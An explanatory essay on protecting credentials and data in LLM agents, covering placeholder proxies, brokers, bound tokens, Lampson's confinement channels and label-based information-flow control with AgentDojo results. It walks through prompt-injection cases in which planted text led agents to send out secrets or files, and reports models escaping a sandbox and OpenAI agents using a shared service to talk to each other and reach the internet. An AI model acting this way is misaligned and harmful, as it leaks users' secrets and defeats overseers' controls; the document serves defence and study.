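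Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often credentials leak through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. They sampled 17,022 skills from a marketplace, searched them for signs of credential handling, and ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials. They found leaks in 520 skills (3.1%), of which 83 were malicious and the rest careless. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the careless flaws. In ordinary software, a line that prints a key shows it to the developer, but agent frameworks pass printed output to the model. The sample comes from one marketplace, and because the search began with keywords, the study could have missed leaks in skills that contained none of them.

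Removing a key from the original code may not be enough, because only cancelling it makes every copy useless. Developers removed keys from 107 skills after the disclosure, but the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies.

### Two leaks and the principles that failed

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes eleven attacks. In two of them, planted text led a coding agent (Claude Code in one case, Devin in the other) to send out secrets from its environment. Both attacks violated least privilege and secure information flow.

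Least privilege failed in Claude Code because the agent could run a wide range of shell commands with any arguments, whatever the task. For Devin, the paper recommends refusing to read files containing secrets unless the current task needs them. Secure information flow failed because nothing stopped secrets the agent had read from reaching an unknown server.

Credential isolation would have protected the keys in both cases, even if the rest of each attack had succeeded. The attacks could still have leaked source code, which the agents had to read to do their work.

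Models may also get around restrictions without any attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It recommends keeping credentials out of the sandbox so that neither an attacker nor the model itself can send them out from there.

### Three designs for the invoice assistant

Developers can isolate the payments key by giving the model a placeholder, by putting a broker between the model and the payment service, or by replacing the key with bound tokens, which only one caller can use. The table compares these methods with carelessly leaving the key in the model's context. The comparison assumes that the broker and the bound token each have a list of approved payees.

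| Attack | Key in context | Placeholder | Broker with typed operations | Bound token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the assistant to email the key to the stranger | possible | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Get the assistant to pay the stranger's account | possible | possible | blocked | blocked |
| Get the assistant to pay the wrong approved payee | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Reuse a credential copied from the payment service's logs | possible | possible | possible | blocked |

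### A placeholder that a proxy replaces

In the placeholder design, the model works in a sandbox where the environment variable for the payments key holds a meaningless string, the placeholder. To pay Acme, the model writes a complete request to the payment service, with Acme's account number, the amount, 1,240 euros, and the placeholder where the key belongs. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts the request, checks that it is going to the payment service, and replaces the placeholder with the real key.

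Several companies now offer this. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a vault for a hosted agent service, where the operator stores each key with the domains that may receive it. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, uses a proxy on the host machine, and the sandbox contains only a marker such as `proxy-managed` in place of the key. The main attraction is that existing command-line programs usually work unchanged, because they still look for a key in an environment variable.

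The model sees the placeholder, the rest of the request and the response. If it emails the placeholder to the stranger, the stranger gets a string that no payment service accepts. But a hijacked model can still send the payment service any request that the key permits. If it requests a payment to the stranger's account, the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. The credential proxy in *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, also limits the rate and size of requests, but a single fraudulent payment would fall within most such limits.

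The key could also leak through the response. According to Anthropic's developer reference, an operator can choose whether the proxy may replace the placeholder with the key in a request's headers or in its body. Suppose the proxy replaces it anywhere in the body, and the payment service lets customers attach a note to each payment. A hijacked model could put the placeholder in the note, then read the real key in the payment history. Replacing the placeholder only in the one header that needs the key prevents this, unless the service repeats the request's headers in a response.

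An attacker can also supply their own key. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had a filter that allowed traffic only to approved domains, including Anthropic's own service. According to Anthropic, an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key for that service. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, and the filter allowed this because the domain was approved. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. The company now thinks of approving a domain as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent access to every function on that domain.

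The placeholder design removes the model from the trusted computing base for the key's secrecy, but adds the proxy, the vault and the list of domains. The proxy must also decrypt the sandbox's web traffic to replace the placeholder with the key. In the design described in Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, for an agent called Hermes, this requires a certificate authority whose private key must also be kept secret. Anyone who stole that private key could impersonate other websites to programs that trust the authority. New code is also a risk. Anthropic says that its standard isolation software held up, but the filter it had written itself failed.

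Kenney and colleagues tested a similar design, in which the model names a connection and a trusted gateway adds the key. All 16 of their checks had the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it held no key. No key appeared in the responses from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, in the environment variables, or in the usual credential files. One connection failed because the gateway put the key in a header when the service expected it in the web address, but this leaked nothing.

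The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and did not test redirected requests or a hostile service at an approved address. They also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, using their own judgement to score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The score for a pasted key fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because hiding a key does not reduce what the key can do.

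### A broker that offers typed operations

A broker can write the request instead of the model. It offers an operation such as `pay(payee, amount, invoice)`, which accepts only payees on a list and amounts below a ceiling. The model calls `pay` with "Acme", 1,240 and the invoice number. The broker looks up Acme's account in its own records, checks the ceiling, builds the request, adds the key and returns a receipt.

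The model receives the names of the payees and the receipt, but not the key or the request. The list of payees prevents payments to the stranger's account but, as before, not payments to the wrong approved payee or of the wrong amount. A hijacked model could also pay the same invoice repeatedly unless the broker checks for repeat payments. If the broker accepts any text as the invoice number, the model could use that field to send private information to the payee.

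The trusted computing base now includes the broker, its key store, the payee list and the ceiling. The harness can stay outside the trusted computing base if the operating system prevents it from reading the broker's memory or editing the broker's settings. However, developers have to write an operation for every kind of request, and the agent can't do anything they didn't anticipate. The placeholder design needs far less work for each service.

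Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a more general broker. They published it in April 2026 and wrote the prototype in the programming language Rust. It handles web requests and remote commands over SSH. A web request takes six steps:

1. The agent opens a session. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so a program cannot claim to be another one.
2. The agent asks for a capability, naming a stored secret and the limits it wants, such as one web host, one path and a set form for the body of the request.
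3. A policy engine grants the request, refuses it or demands further approval.
4. The agent receives a handle. It presents this with each request, along with a sequence number, a value that it never reuses, and the time.
5. The broker checks the handle, its expiry date, the number of uses so far and the limits. It rejects any login header that the agent has added, inserts the real key, sends the request and removes credentials from the response.
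6. The broker records the action in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

The handle comes close to the strict definition of a capability, since it identifies a secret and permits a particular use of it. It works only in the session that requested it, so if the model emails it to a stranger, the stranger can't use it. But the agent proposes its own limits in step 2. If the policy engine approved every request, a hijacked model could obtain a very broad capability, so the protection depends on the policy.

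The request body check can enforce part of a payment rule. CapSeal describes permitted bodies using the JSON Type Definition standard, which can restrict the payee to a fixed list of values but has no general way to cap an amount. The policy engine would have to enforce a limit of 2,000 euros.

For SSH, the broker runs the command itself instead of signing login requests for the agent. Jin and colleagues rejected a signing service because it is hard to control where its signatures end up, which also caused trouble for `ssh-agent`. The broker permits only commands that match a template and checks the server's host key against the expected one. Workflows that rely on forwarding the user's own SSH agent have to change.

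In CapSeal's threat model, an attacker can influence everything the language model reads, make the agent request capabilities, and control outside services. The trusted computing base consists of the broker, the policy engine, the secret store, the log and the operating system's separation of processes. The design does not protect against an attacker who has superuser access to the same machine and can read the broker's memory.

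Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. They used scripted tasks that were harmless, asked for the key, or tried to use it for something forbidden:

| Result | Baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed a web key when prompted | 100% | 0% |
| Revealed an SSH credential when prompted | 0% | 0% |
| Used a credential outside its permitted scope | 0% | 0% |
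| Completed the harmless task | 100% | 100% |

The first row is good evidence that the broker keeps web keys out of the agent's output. The second and third rows provide little evidence about CapSeal because the baselines did equally well, so the tests do not show that CapSeal's limits stop misuse that would otherwise have succeeded. The confidence interval for the zero rates runs up to 3.7%, which is what 100 trials without a failure would give.

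The broker adds little delay. A web request to a server on the same machine took a median of 0.160 milliseconds without it and 0.309 with it. For an SSH command over an open connection, the medians were 7.470 and 7.678 milliseconds. A user would not notice the difference in a real payment, which has to cross the internet and wait for a model to write the call. The larger burden is writing and maintaining the policies, which Jin and colleagues did not measure.

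### Tokens that work only for one caller

A broker that uses a bearer token still has to send it to the payment service, and anyone who copies it there can use it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists recent, larger thefts. In 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. A worm called Shai-Hulud stole tokens for publishing software and, because the tokens worked from any machine, used them to spread into packages that its victims maintained.

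A service can bind a token to a private key so that someone who copies only the token cannot use it. With a method called DPoP, the caller signs a proof with that key for each request, and the service refuses the token without that proof.

Ganesan's design gives an agent a separate authenticator, a process that keeps private keys in a computer's security hardware. It combines bound tokens with a mandate, a statement signed by a person that limits what the agent may do. Applied to the invoice, it would work as follows:

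1. The user signs a mandate with a passkey, the kind of key that phones and computers use to sign in to websites. It allows the assistant to pay listed payees up to a ceiling until a certain date, with fresh approval above 1,000 euros.
2. The model proposes paying Acme 1,240 euros.
3. The harness opens a connection to the payment service and gives the authenticator the service's address. The model cannot supply this address.
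4. The authenticator checks the mandate and sends the exact payment to the user's phone for approval. It then signs a statement containing the address, the payment, a counter and a fresh challenge from the service.
5. The payment service checks the signature, the mandate and the approval, and issues a short-lived token that works only with the authenticator's key.

The model sees the result of the payment. Even if the bound token reached the model's context, the stranger could not use it elsewhere. A hijacked model can still request any payment that the mandate permits without approval, and it can ask the user to approve others. Users may not read those requests carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

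The trusted computing base includes the authenticator, its hardware, the mandate and the user's phone. The harness is back in the base, because it reports which service the connection has reached. The payment service has to check much more than it does for a bearer token. This could be an obstacle, since the user cannot make a service adopt new checks. For services that don't adopt them, Ganesan suggests a broker that holds an ordinary token.

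Other programs on the user's computer could also ask the authenticator to sign. It refuses any process it did not launch, but Ganesan concedes that some operating systems make this hard to verify. An attacker with administrator access is outside the threat model. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of speed or resistance to attack. Token binding relies on established cryptography, but the mandate's usefulness, like that of CapSeal's policy, depends on how narrowly someone writes it.

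### What products and standards specify

The first version of Anthropic's hosted agent service put the harness, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote in one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker only had to plant an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment, which contained the tokens. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions but did not want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly able model could not do with them, so it moved the credentials out of the sandbox where Claude's code ran.

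Before the agent starts, the service now uses an access token to set up the connection to Git, which programmers use to share code. Anthropic says the agent never handles this token. For outside tools, the agent calls a proxy with a token for its session, and the proxy fetches the real credential from a vault. The harness never receives that credential. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the vault selects the credential by the web address of the tool's server.

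On a user's own computer, this protection is more often optional. Claude Cowork leaves credentials in the computer's keychain and gives its virtual machine a limited token that the user can cancel separately. But for Claude Code, Anthropic presents a proxy outside the agent's environment as extra hardening for high-security deployments.

According to OpenAI's documentation, its hosted shell gives containers no outbound network access by default. To allow access, an organisation's administrator must first approve a list of domains, and each request can then permit some of them. OpenAI warns that an attacker may use an approved domain to receive stolen data. A container with no network access cannot send out a credential itself, but its output still returns to the model, which may have other tools that can.

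Software on a machine rented from Amazon or Google has a form of ambient authority, because it can request credentials for the machine's account from an internal web address. An agent that can fetch web pages may be able to reach that address. Kenney and colleagues tried both companies' addresses from their sandbox, and neither responded. Cloud providers also support workload identity, which lets a service exchange proof of where it is running for a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a permanent key. Ganesan objects that these systems do not record which person approved the agent's work and are poorly suited to developers' laptops.

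The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. According to Ganesan, its authorisation rules use OAuth and provide limited scopes and expiry dates, but tokens are bearer tokens by default and the rules do not cover where the client keeps its keys. Extensions add DPoP and workload identity. Use lags well behind the standard. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

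The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, says that the security of MCP's controls depends on how carefully people implement them. It also says that identity systems such as OAuth assumed predictable software acting for a single person or machine, an assumption that fits agents poorly.

### Credentials and content

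The payments key and Acme's email are both private, but the model can use the key without reading it. A simple test is to replace an item with a random label and ask whether the model could still make the right decision. The assistant would choose the same payment with a label in place of the key, so the key is a credential. It could not know how much to pay with a label in place of the invoice, so the invoice is content.

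Some items that are not secret also pass this test. The model does not need Acme's account number, only a name that the broker can match to it. Keeping such details from the model helps prevent errors and manipulation as well as leaks.

The test is harder to apply when a credential arrives inside content. Suppose the stranger asks the payment service to reset the user's password, and the service emails a recovery code to the mailbox that the assistant reads. The code is a credential, since its digits don't affect any decision about the invoice, but the model will probably read it before any program has identified it as one. If the model then follows the stranger's instruction to forward the code, the stranger may take over the account and create a new payments key, which would defeat the purpose of isolating the old one. Making the code work only in the browser session that requested it would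 not help, because the stranger started that session.

A mailbox that receives recovery codes is, in effect, a credential for every account that relies on it. A filter could replace the codes with placeholders before the model reads the mail, but codes come in many forms and can look like order numbers. Keeping the payment service's messages out of the assistant's searches, or sending them to another mailbox, is more reliable. The user can also choose a service that does not reset accounts by email.

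A password the user types on a screen the model watches is also a credential. Most login forms show dots, so a screenshot reveals only the password's length. But if the user clicks "show password" or types it into a program that does not hide it, a screenshot puts the password in the model's context. If the model does the typing, it needs the password as text.

Users can enter credentials through a separate input that the model cannot observe. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the model can request a secret by name and give a reason. The user types the value into a masked prompt, and OpenClaw's own software writes it directly to the store, so it never enters the conversation. For a website, the harness could stop taking screenshots until the login is complete.

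After the login, the browser still holds a session token, and the model can use everything in the account without seeing the token or the password. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers offer a "logged out" mode, where the agent browses without the user's credentials. This removes the risk to the account, but the agent can't do any task that needs a login.

Keeping a credential secret does not protect the data it gives access to. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, a malicious message in a public GitHub project led an agent to read private projects and publish their contents. The attacker did not need the agent's token, because the agent used it on the attacker's behalf. A narrower token would have limited what the agent could read, but protecting the data it did read would have required restricting where the agent could send it.

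## Confinement and information-flow control

A broker can keep the payments key out of the model's context, but the model has to read the user's mail, and it can repeat anything it has read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same problem for a customer who runs someone else's program on private data.

Designers could already stop a program, which Lampson called a service, from reading files that the customer had not granted to it. The service might still do its job badly or leak the customer's data to its own owner. Bad work leaves wrong results, which the customer can use to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

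Confining a program means preventing it from leaking secrets, whatever it does. A confined program may stop working, because the system may trap it when it tries to send data out.

### Three kinds of channel

Lampson listed every way he could think of for a service to leak, and sorted them into three kinds of channel:

| Channel | What it is | Lampson's example | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
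| Storage | anything the operating system keeps that the service can change and another program can read | a temporary file that the service's owner can open | a shared calendar entry |
| Legitimate | an output that the job requires | the bill for the service | the amount of the payment |
| Covert | something that nobody intended to carry information | the service's effect on the computer's speed | the time at which the payment goes out |

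A service can use a storage channel without writing anything. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A service that may only read a file can therefore send its owner one bit by holding the file open or closing it, because the owner's program can try to open the file for writing and see whether the system refuses. With two more files as clocks, one to announce each bit and one to confirm its arrival, the two programs can pass any amount of data. Lampson proposed letting the service continue reading from a private copy when another program wants to write, so that the attempt reveals nothing.

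The system cannot close the billing channel because the owner has to receive a copy of the bill. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A payment amount can carry a similar amount of information. A ceiling of 2,000 euros allows 200,000 amounts in whole cents, enough to convey any five-digit number. A hijacked model could send a payee a short code from another email by paying a slightly wrong amount.

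### Lampson's rules

A confined program must have no memory from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect a customer's data during one call and give that data to the program's owner in a later one. Agents with long-term memory do not meet this requirement.

*Total isolation*, which forbids a program to call any other program, is enough to confine a program that keeps no information between calls. Lampson dismissed the rule as impractical, because a program needs the operating system even to read a file, and the file-lock trick shows that harmless-looking requests can leak information. The operating system also does work for a program that makes no requests, such as moving its memory to disk, and other programs can notice the slowdown. An agent in total isolation could not search the mailbox or pay anyone.

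*Transitivity* is more practical. If a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program not to leak or confine it too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited a program that was neither trustworthy nor confined. The agents ran in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, but the sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages. The agents used the service's writable storage to communicate with one another and got it to make internet requests for them.

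Under *masking*, the customer determines everything the service puts into the legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the customer could calculate the charge from published prices, and the service could refuse the job if it disagreed. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program's behaviour match the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. This can take a lot of resources, so Lampson also allowed the less demanding option of limiting how much data a covert channel can carry and accepting the remaining leak.

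Capability systems can confine a program by never giving it a reference to an outsider, but the invoice assistant must send mail and money to outsiders. Its permission to send should therefore depend on what it has read.

### Labels

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label over to anything derived from it, and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. Dorothy Denning formalized the idea mathematically in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues applied it to agents at Microsoft in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

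The labels form a lattice. A ⊑ B means that label B is at least as restrictive as label A. Any two labels have a join, written A ⊔ B, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The simplest lattice for secrecy has two labels, L for public data and H for secret data, with L ⊑ H. Data derived from both is secret, so L ⊔ H = H. Data may flow only to places whose labels are at least as restrictive as its own.

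A separate lattice covers integrity, meaning how far the system trusts the data's source. Its labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U, because only untrusted data needs restricting. Data derived from both is untrusted, so T ⊔ U = U.

Each item carries a pair of labels. The least restrictive pair is (T, L), trusted and public, and the most restrictive is (U, H), untrusted and secret. Neither (T, H) nor (U, L) is above the other, and their join is (U, H).

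A secrecy label can also be a list of people who may read the data. The join is then the intersection of the lists, because a summary of two documents should go only to people who may read both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker, in which Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has asked about them. The agent reads both emails, so its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the system does not send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on the preview, the system could send him the reply.

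Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider two rules enough for most practical cases:

- *Trusted action*: a tool call with real consequences may run only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context.
- *Permitted flow*: a call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

A tool that sends data can require both that the agent is working from trusted text and that the recipients could already see the data, or it can accept either condition. If it accepts either, an agent working from trusted text can deliberately reveal private data, as when the user tells it to forward a contract to a lawyer, but an agent that has read a stranger's text can send data only to people who could already see it.

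### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, an information-flow tracker can determine which other variables a given variable depends on. A language model computes each word of its output from its whole context, and nobody can yet reliably trace which parts affected a given word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore concludes that the output must take the labels of all the inputs.

The labels then spread until they stop being useful, a problem researchers call label explosion or label creep. Suppose the assistant starts with the user's request, labelled (T, L), and reads one email, labelled (U, H). Everything the model writes afterwards, including its tool calls, is (U, H). The trusted-action rule blocks the payment to Acme even if the stranger never wrote, because the assistant had to read Acme's email to know how much to pay.

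Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread of the sensitive label, because a sensitive document then affects only the agent that reads it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can help. Their simulation generated tasks of up to 20 interdependent tool calls, distributed the calls among agents, and marked some as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive data kept the label for the rest of the task. They defined lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it.

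Labels spread less when agents could talk directly than when messages passed through other agents, which picked up the labels. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the loss was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than in an ideal arrangement. Adding agents helped, but in the best-performing networks the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as a banking agent that handles all the financial data, also helped. Even the ideal arrangement had considerable losses, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a practical system also needs a way to remove labels. The simulation did not run a language model and treated every labelled call as a potential loss, so it shows how labels spread but not how many real tasks would fail.

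Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced the output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels from an agent running the small open model Qwen3-8B, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. A policy that blocked untrusted calls with side effects still stopped all 34 attack calls, but with so few calls, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%. The estimator also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker can look for text that influences the model without being detected.

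### Hiding text from the model that plans

The labels would not spread if the model that chooses the actions never read the untrusted text. Simon Willison proposed such a design, the Dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a privileged model that has the tools and never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model that reads that content and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, and the privileged model can have `$VAR1` shown to the user without reading its contents.

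FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, combines this pattern with labels. The harness starts with an empty context labelled (T, L) and works as follows:

1. When a tool returns a result, the harness labels each part of it. A calendar event might have a trusted date and an untrusted description.
2. If a part has a more restrictive label than the context, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0.body#`. Other parts go into the context as usual.
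3. The planning model can use the variable's name as an argument in a later tool call. The harness substitutes the contents, which keep their own label.
4. If the planning model needs a fact from the variable, it sends a question to the quarantined model and specifies the type of the answer, such as a yes-or-no value. The harness prevents the quarantined model from producing anything that does not fit the type, and stores the answer in a new variable.
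5. If the planning model has to see a value before it can decide what to do, it can inspect the variable. The context then takes on the variable's label.
6. Before each tool call, the harness compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the tool's policy, and runs or refuses the call.

FIDES hides only what would raise the context's label, while simpler designs hide every tool result. Its labels also record each answer's type, and the types are ordered by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no value carries one bit, a choice from a short list carries a little more, and free text can carry anything. A policy can let an untrusted yes-or-no value influence an important action while blocking untrusted text, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit.

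### The invoice with its labels

The following run assumes that the mail server verifies senders' addresses, so the harness can treat those addresses as trusted. As in Costa and colleagues' tests, the harness hides data only if it is untrusted, whether or not it is secret.

| Step | Label | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes "pay the invoice Acme sent this week" | request (T, L) | (T, L) |
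| The planning model calls the mail search | call (T, L), allowed | (T, L) |
| The harness shows the two senders' addresses | addresses (T, H) | (T, H) |
| The harness hides the two message bodies in `#mail_0#` and `#mail_1#` | bodies (U, H) | (T, H) |
| The quarantined model reads `#mail_0#`, from Acme, and returns the total as a number in `#total#` | total (U, H, number) | (T, H) |
| The planning model calls `pay("Acme", #total#)` | call (T, H), payee (T, H), amount (U, H, number) | allowed |

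The payment policy here requires a trusted call and a trusted payee, and accepts an untrusted amount if it is a number. The broker looks up Acme's account and applies its ceiling, without anyone opening the stranger's message. The policy permits the secret amount to go to Acme because the decision to pay came from a trusted context.

If the planning model inspects both messages instead, the context becomes (U, H). If the stranger's text then causes the model to try to pay another account or email out the mailbox's contents, the harness blocks the call. It also blocks the correct payment to Acme unless the user approves it.

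In the first run, an attacker who has taken over Acme's mailbox could still use the message to tell the quarantined model to return 1,999, a valid number below the ceiling. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text can manipulate the quarantined model's answers. They suggest that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well, but then a person would have to supply or confirm the amount.

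FIDES also trusts the planning model. Its labels record where text came from, so a bad payment that the model chose by mistake or for its own reasons would still come from a trusted context and pass the check. A payee list and a payment limit are still needed because they apply whatever the cause.

### When the next step depends on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response will complete it whatever the data contains. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent because the planning model can forward them without reading them. The task is still data-independent if the emails must be summarised first, because the quarantined model can summarise them. Paying the total on Acme's invoice is also data-independent, because the assistant makes the same calls whatever the total is.

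A task is *data-dependent* if different data requires different tool calls. If the user asks the assistant to create a calendar event for any meeting request in the mailbox, the planning model has to learn whether there is one. FIDES can reduce this to a yes-or-no question, and the quarantined model can then extract the date and participants for the calendar tool.

Some tasks cannot be reduced this way. If the user says "do whatever the landlord's email asks", the email has to determine the calls, so a system that forbids this cannot comply without help. The trusted-action rule blocks consequential calls after the email is inspected.

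Kolluri and colleagues contrast FIDES with CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. CaMeL's plan cannot depend on tool results, whereas a FIDES agent may inspect them and accept the resulting restrictions. Willison describes CaMeL as improving on the Dual LLM pattern by having the privileged model write a program in a purpose-built, sandboxed language. The program specifies which tools to call and how to pass results between them, so the system can track tainted data from start to finish. According to Santos-Grueiro's *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL derives the program from the user's trusted request and runs it with capabilities.

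### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and Slack. Costa and colleagues used its 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals and paired each task with every attack goal in the same environment. The attacks hid instructions in the data that the tools returned, and the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

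With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the security, and the purpose of the hidden variables was to preserve usefulness.

The figure of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues examined such cases and discounted them. In some, AgentDojo had counted a call that the policy blocked or a harmless action that the policy allowed. In others, planted text changed only what the agent wrote, for example by getting it to praise a particular hotel, which FIDES does not aim to prevent.

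Costa and colleagues also labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered every route the attackers took. A developer who labels a real mailbox cannot be sure that the labels cover every route an attacker will take.

The checks made the agents much less useful. This table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four environments:

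| Model | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's using GPT-4o, and 16 points higher using o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. With the checks off, hiding the data lowered FIDES's completion rate by 6.3 points using o1 and 23.7 using GPT-4o, which often confused the variables. Even with o1, the whole defence lowered the completion rate by about 23 points, comparing FIDES with checks on to an unprotected agent.

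Most of GPT-4o's failures under FIDES were intended. For example, the policy blocked many of the banking tasks because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file. Some successes were due to luck. In one task, the agent had to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. GPT-4o changed it after judging a transaction suspicious based on its size, without reading the hidden description.

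For money transfers, the benchmark policy required a trusted call but ignored the labels of the arguments. Under a trusted plan to "pay the account given in the invoice", this policy would let an agent pay whatever account number the quarantined model extracted. The policy in the invoice example is stricter because it requires a trusted payee.

Stricter checks on arguments can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *SPA* (2026), an agent with a plan-first design completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks, and four attacks succeeded. With checks, no attack succeeded in 949 runs, but the agent completed only 29.0% of the tasks. The checks stopped about 53% of the trials, typically because the agent tried to use untrusted output as an argument to a tool that required trusted data. These results are not directly comparable with those of FIDES because the agent design and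 the model may both differ.

### Newer models and fewer approvals

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the full version of o1 that December. Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Costa's, tested newer models. They argued that the earlier comparison was unfair because it compared against an unprotected agent that acts without asking anyone, whereas products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions. They therefore counted how often each agent would need a person.

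They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model knows the labels and the policies. Before it reveals a variable, it has to explain why this is necessary and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. The results with OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
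|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed more tasks with no approvals than the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. Labels therefore seem to hinder an agent much less when the alternative is a user who has to approve every payment. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and a model that plans better might need even fewer approvals. But some tasks will always need a person under these rules, because the right action depends on untrusted text.

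On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted the unprotected agent from its task, depending on the site and the model. The user tasks involved only posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never needed to read what strangers had written.

Prudentia is slower and more expensive than the simpler agents. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost on average 0.38 US cents for the basic agent with label checks, 1.54 cents for FIDES and 3.86 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

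### Declassification and endorsement

If labels can only become more restrictive, private data can never leave the system and outside information can never lead to action. Practical systems therefore allow controlled exceptions. *Declassification* lowers the secrecy label of data, as when a user agrees to send a private document to an accountant. *Endorsement* raises the trust label of data, as when a user reads an email and confirms that the agent may act on it.

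Anyone who can make exceptions can undo the protection, so hostile text must not be able to trigger an exception. Costa and colleagues use a principle called robust declassification, under which only a decision made in a trusted context may release private data. A stranger's email can contain instructions for the assistant to reveal the user's mail, but a context containing that email is untrusted and cannot authorise the release.

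In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, only an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer may set the policy. Outside content cannot extend its own permissions, even if the system knows who wrote it. A digital signature proves where a message came from but not that it is safe or correct. An email signed by Acme can still contain an error, or an instruction from someone who has broken into Acme's account.

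Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse data while the agent is working. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten separate calls. Endorsing the email reduces this to one approval.

The single approval is also riskier, because a planted eleventh item would become trusted along with the rest. The experiments assume the user would notice it, though frequent prompts can make people approve without much thought. An approval for one tool call at least shows the user a specific action. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether it is right to reveal something usually depends on the situation, so they preferred to ask about each call.

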